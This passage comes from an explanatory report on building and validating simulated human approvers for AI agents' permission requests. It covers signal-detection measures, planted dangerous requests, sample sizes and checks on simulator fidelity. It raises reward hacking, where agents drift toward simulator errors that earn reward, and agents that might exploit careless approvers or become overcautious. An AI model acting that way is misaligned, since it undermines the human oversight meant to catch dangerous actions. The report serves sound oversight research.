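The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −2.03 for 2.1%. For approver A from the first section's example, *d*′ is 1.28 + 2.03, or about 3.3.

| Approver | Catch rate | False-denial rate | *d*′ | *c* |
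|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2.1% | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 10% | 2.9% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Volunteers with the plainest prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Volunteers with the fullest prompt | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Yan, every action decided | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 | 0.7 |

A and B have the same approval rate, but A is far more sensitive. The measures also confirm that the fullest prompt from Hossain and colleagues did more than make people quicker to deny. If that had been its only effect, the same rise in false denials would have brought the catch rate to about 57%, not 76%. These figures are rough, because pooling answers from people with different thresholds tends to understate each person's sensitivity.

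A and B differ mostly in sensitivity, even though B's criterion is much higher. B is much worse than A at recognising danger, but no more tolerant of it. In this model, an approver denies a request when the evidence is at least *e*<sup>*cd*′</sup> times as likely to come from a dangerous request as from a harmless one. This threshold is about 3.4 for A and 2.6 for B. When 1% of requests are dangerous, A therefore behaves as if a missed danger were about 29 times as bad as a false denial, and B as if it were about 38 times as bad.

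This matters to anyone adjusting a model approver to resemble people. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) found that training could shift how readily four language models acted without significantly changing their sensitivity. But suppose a developer made A lenient enough to match B's 10% catch rate for dangerous requests, without changing A's sensitivity. The agent would almost never have a harmless request denied, because A would wrongly deny only about two in a million, whereas B denies 29 in 990.

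Making A skip requests at random would make it more lifelike, but not lifelike enough. If A read one request in nine and approved the rest, its catch rate would be 10% and its false-denial rate about 0.2%. The developer would still have to add the denials people make for other reasons, such as wanting the job done differently.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that explanations can move a model's criterion. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models caught at least 99% of the errors, whatever the explanation. But as the explanations became more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to 96%. The two most advanced models barely changed.

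People can respond in the opposite way. iPhone users, for example, were more likely to grant a request that came with an explanation. A model approver could therefore match people's decisions on commands that come without an explanation but differ from them when the agent explains itself.

Small samples need a correction, because a catch rate of 0% or 100% makes *d*′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of dangerous requests. Someone who catches six out of six then counts as catching 6.5 out of 7, or 93%.

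### What averages leave out

Two approvers can have the same sensitivity and criterion over a whole session and still affect an agent differently. A developer should also compare people and the stand-in on these measures:

| Measure | How to collect it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Change in catch rate | Plant dangerous requests early and late in sessions | A stand-in that never tires, or tires too fast |
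| Spread between approvers | Give many people the same requests | A pool in which everyone has average habits |
| Consistency | Repeat some requests later | A stand-in that changes its mind too often |
| Response time | Record the time from display to click | Answers given too fast for anyone to have read the request |

Response time is hard to interpret because a fast answer may be careless or may come from someone who has seen the command many times and knows it is safe. The catch rate among fast answers would show whether they are reliable. For a stand-in, the relevant time is how long the agent waits for an answer, not how long the model takes to compute one.

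A stand-in's reasons for denying requests matter too, because one that denies the right requests for the wrong reasons would probably fail once the requests changed. *TellOnce* (2026) checked a simulated user of coding agents against 357 moments when one of five AI researchers had corrected an agent and 433 similar moments when they hadn't. In the moments with a correction, the simulated user's feedback recovered the researcher's underlying preference 67% of the time.

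On all of these measures, a stand-in can be expected to match people only as closely as people match one another. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) sorted conversations with chatbots into 500 types of user behaviour and compared how often each type occurred. On coding tasks, the distance between two groups of real users was 0.028, on a scale where 0 means identical. The closest of 24 simulators was 0.246 away from real users. Simulators with different habits came closer to real users when combined than either did alone.

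A stand-in can match people almost as closely as they match one another on one measure, yet fall far short on another. Zhou and colleagues collected three separate batches of human conversations on the same customer-service tasks. The agent's success rates differed by 8.1 percentage points between batches, and by 9.6 points between people and GPT-4o playing the customer. On communication style, however, the batches scored 87.4 out of 100 when compared with one another, and GPT-4o scored 31.5.

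Standard tests of whether a model can replace human annotators also need to be used with care. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes one that leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as the omitted one does. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts this test to annotators who judged different items.

A script that approves everything could pass this test, though, on a log of ordinary permission requests. If people deny few requests and rarely the same ones, the script matches each person more often than people match each other. The developer therefore has to run the test separately on dangerous requests.

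### How many planted requests are enough?

Real dangers are too rare and too hard to label for most of these measurements, so the developer has to plant some. Suppose the aim is to confirm the fall from 17% to 5% between Anthropic's early and late testers. The number of planted requests needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0475 + 0.1411)}{0.0144} \approx 103$$

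Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two catch rates, and the constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the usual 5% level. The total is about 206 planted requests, or about 240 with a more cautious version of the formula. Smaller differences need far more requests. For example, telling a catch rate of 13.6% from one of 17% would take about 1,750 in each group.

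Anthropic planted one command per person. With that design, the study would need 206 people, or 103 in each of two groups. If each person instead judged ten planted commands, and one person's answers had a correlation of 0.2 with each other, each group would need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many judgements, or about 290 from 29 people. Planting ten dangers in a short session would also make danger seem common and put people on guard. If only one request in 100 were planted and each decision took eight seconds, 206 planted requests would require about 46 hours of human work.

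Comparing people with a stand-in requires fewer human decisions, because the developer can run the stand-in thousands of times and learn its rate almost exactly. About 60 human decisions would then be enough to tell a true human rate of 5% from a stand-in's 17%.

According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, many countries already require airport security systems to add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners learn immediately when they have caught one, and must retrain if they fall below a monthly standard. The immediate feedback can itself improve detection, so a study of ordinary behaviour should withhold it until the end.

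The planted dangers also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that some of the added images contain visible flaws or implausible scenes. Approvers could likewise spot a planted command by its odd file path. The developer should also randomly assign approvers to see the command early or late, so that hasty people don't all end up in one group.

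### Testing the likeness score

Methods for scoring a stand-in's likeness can miss its faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) spoiled a simulated user in ten ways, such as removing its requirements or telling it to approve broken work. They then checked whether four existing evaluation methods scored the spoiled versions lower. Three detected five or six of the ten faults. The fourth, which they adapted from the customer-service study with 451 people, detected none.

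Some scores ranked the faulty users above the normal ones. In one method, the measure that best separated normal groups from groups told to approve broken work ranked the faulty group higher about 99% of the time. If used for permission requests, such a score would favour stand-ins that approve without checking.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built a set of measures that detected all ten faults, though they designed both the measures and the faults. They counted a fault as detected if any one measure fell reliably, so a method with more measures had more chances to detect it. Their measures of group behaviour did not identify groups in which up to half of the conversations came from users told to approve broken work. Approvers who are careless only some of the time may be just as hard to detect.

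A developer can easily copy the method. For example, they could make one version of the stand-in that approves everything after the fiftieth request and another that denies at random. Unless both versions get a lower likeness score than the original, the score can't show that the original resembles people.

### Fitting a stand-in to recorded decisions

The most obvious way to make a stand-in more human is to train it on people's past decisions. Wu and colleagues predicted people's choices about standing permissions quite well from their earlier ones. But ordinary logs contain few dangerous requests, and the decisions in them reflect the prompt and agent people had at the time.

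In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) used recordings of 89 real coding sessions to simulate the same users working with new agents. One simulator followed a script of the user's recorded messages and the conditions for sending each. Their own simulator first inferred what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what had prompted each request.

On the original recordings, the two simulators reproduced the user's next reply almost equally well, scoring 51.3 and 53.2 out of 100. With new agents, the scripted simulator gave at least one passive reply in 96.1% of sessions, compared with 5.6% for the other. The scripted one often accepted whatever the agent had done because no recorded message fitted. A stand-in for approvers could likewise match its log closely but become too lenient as soon as the agent tried something new. Part of the recorded data should therefore come from an agent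 left out of the stand-in's training data.

Imitation may also miss rare behaviour. *MIMESIS* addresses this by rewarding its simulated users for showing specific awkward habits, such as gradually changing what they ask for, and for timing them plausibly. A developer could reward a simulated approver for approval lapses in the same way, using measurements of people to set the timing.

### Varying the approver at random

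If nobody knows exactly how people will behave, a developer can train the agent with many different approvers. Robotics researchers call this kind of variation domain randomisation. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), Tobin and colleagues trained a vision system in 2017 entirely on artificial images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The system then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use software tools, adding noisy text, temporary errors and distracting tools.

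The best evidence on human fatigue comes from FALCON, the system for which Zhang and colleagues devised their accuracy curve for a tiring expert. FALCON either classifies each image in a series itself or passes it to the expert. Its inputs include the number of images the expert has already handled, and it is rewarded for each correct answer, within a limit on how much work it passes on. In training, each series has a new expert whose starting accuracy, peak, minimum and rate of decline are set at random.

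The table shows average accuracy across different divisions of the work. The last column gives the best competing method that was also trained on varied experts.

| Simulated expert | FALCON, trained on varied experts | FALCON, trained on this kind of expert | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.7% | 79.6% | 77.3% |
| Tires normally | 76.2% | 76.9% | 71.6% |
| Tires rapidly | 71.7% | 72.4% | 67.5% |

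FALCON performed less than one percentage point worse when trained on varied experts than when given the pattern in advance. In a further test, its simulated expert followed a decline measured in radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again outperformed the competing methods.

However, all the experts were simulated, and when they erred, every wrong answer was equally likely, whereas human approvers mostly err towards approval. Like Turan's formula, the curve leaves out lapses caused by rarity or trust. An agent that asks permission also needs training with approvers who vary in these ways. Their sensitivity, criterion and rate of decline should vary independently.

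Too much variety among approvers can make an agent overcautious. In the previous section's invented example, asking about an action with a 10% chance of disaster was worth 0.80 points with a perfect approver and −0.96 with one like Anthropic's testers. If half the approvers are of each kind and the agent can't tell them apart, asking is worth −0.08 on average, so the agent should give up on the action even when a careful person would check it.

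An agent that could tell careful approvers from careless ones would avoid that loss. Whether it then exploits the careless ones or takes extra care with them depends on whether harm they approve still counts against it.

### Checking against real people during training

Comparing the stand-in with people once, before training, isn't enough, because the agent will gradually find the stand-in's weak points. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, measured this in a simulated online shop. The simulator wrongly reported success in 37 of 1,024 attempts after 30 rounds of training, and in 131 after 75 rounds. Wrongly reported failures stayed between 8 and 12, so the agent was drifting towards the errors that earned it reward.

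The researchers then replayed a quarter of the groups of attempts in the real shop software and corrected the rewards. The agent succeeded on 53.5% of test tasks when they chose the groups at random, and on 61.0% when they chose those where a correction would probably change its learning most. This result comes from one training run and 200 test tasks, and software did the checking, but the idea suits expensive human approvers. If people would approve all eight versions of a request, just as the stand-in did, the agent learns nothing new from their answers. Their time would be better spent on requests where they might approve some versions and refuse others.

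Testing with people can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, people answered fewer questions from an assistant trained with impatient simulated users than from an untrained one. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough. Their model of impatience didn't include this, and they propose adding it to the next simulator. People might similarly stop reading an agent's requests once they feel they understand its plan. A developer could test this by planting a dangerous request just after the user approves a plan, and checking whether users catch it less often than the same request placed earlier in the session.
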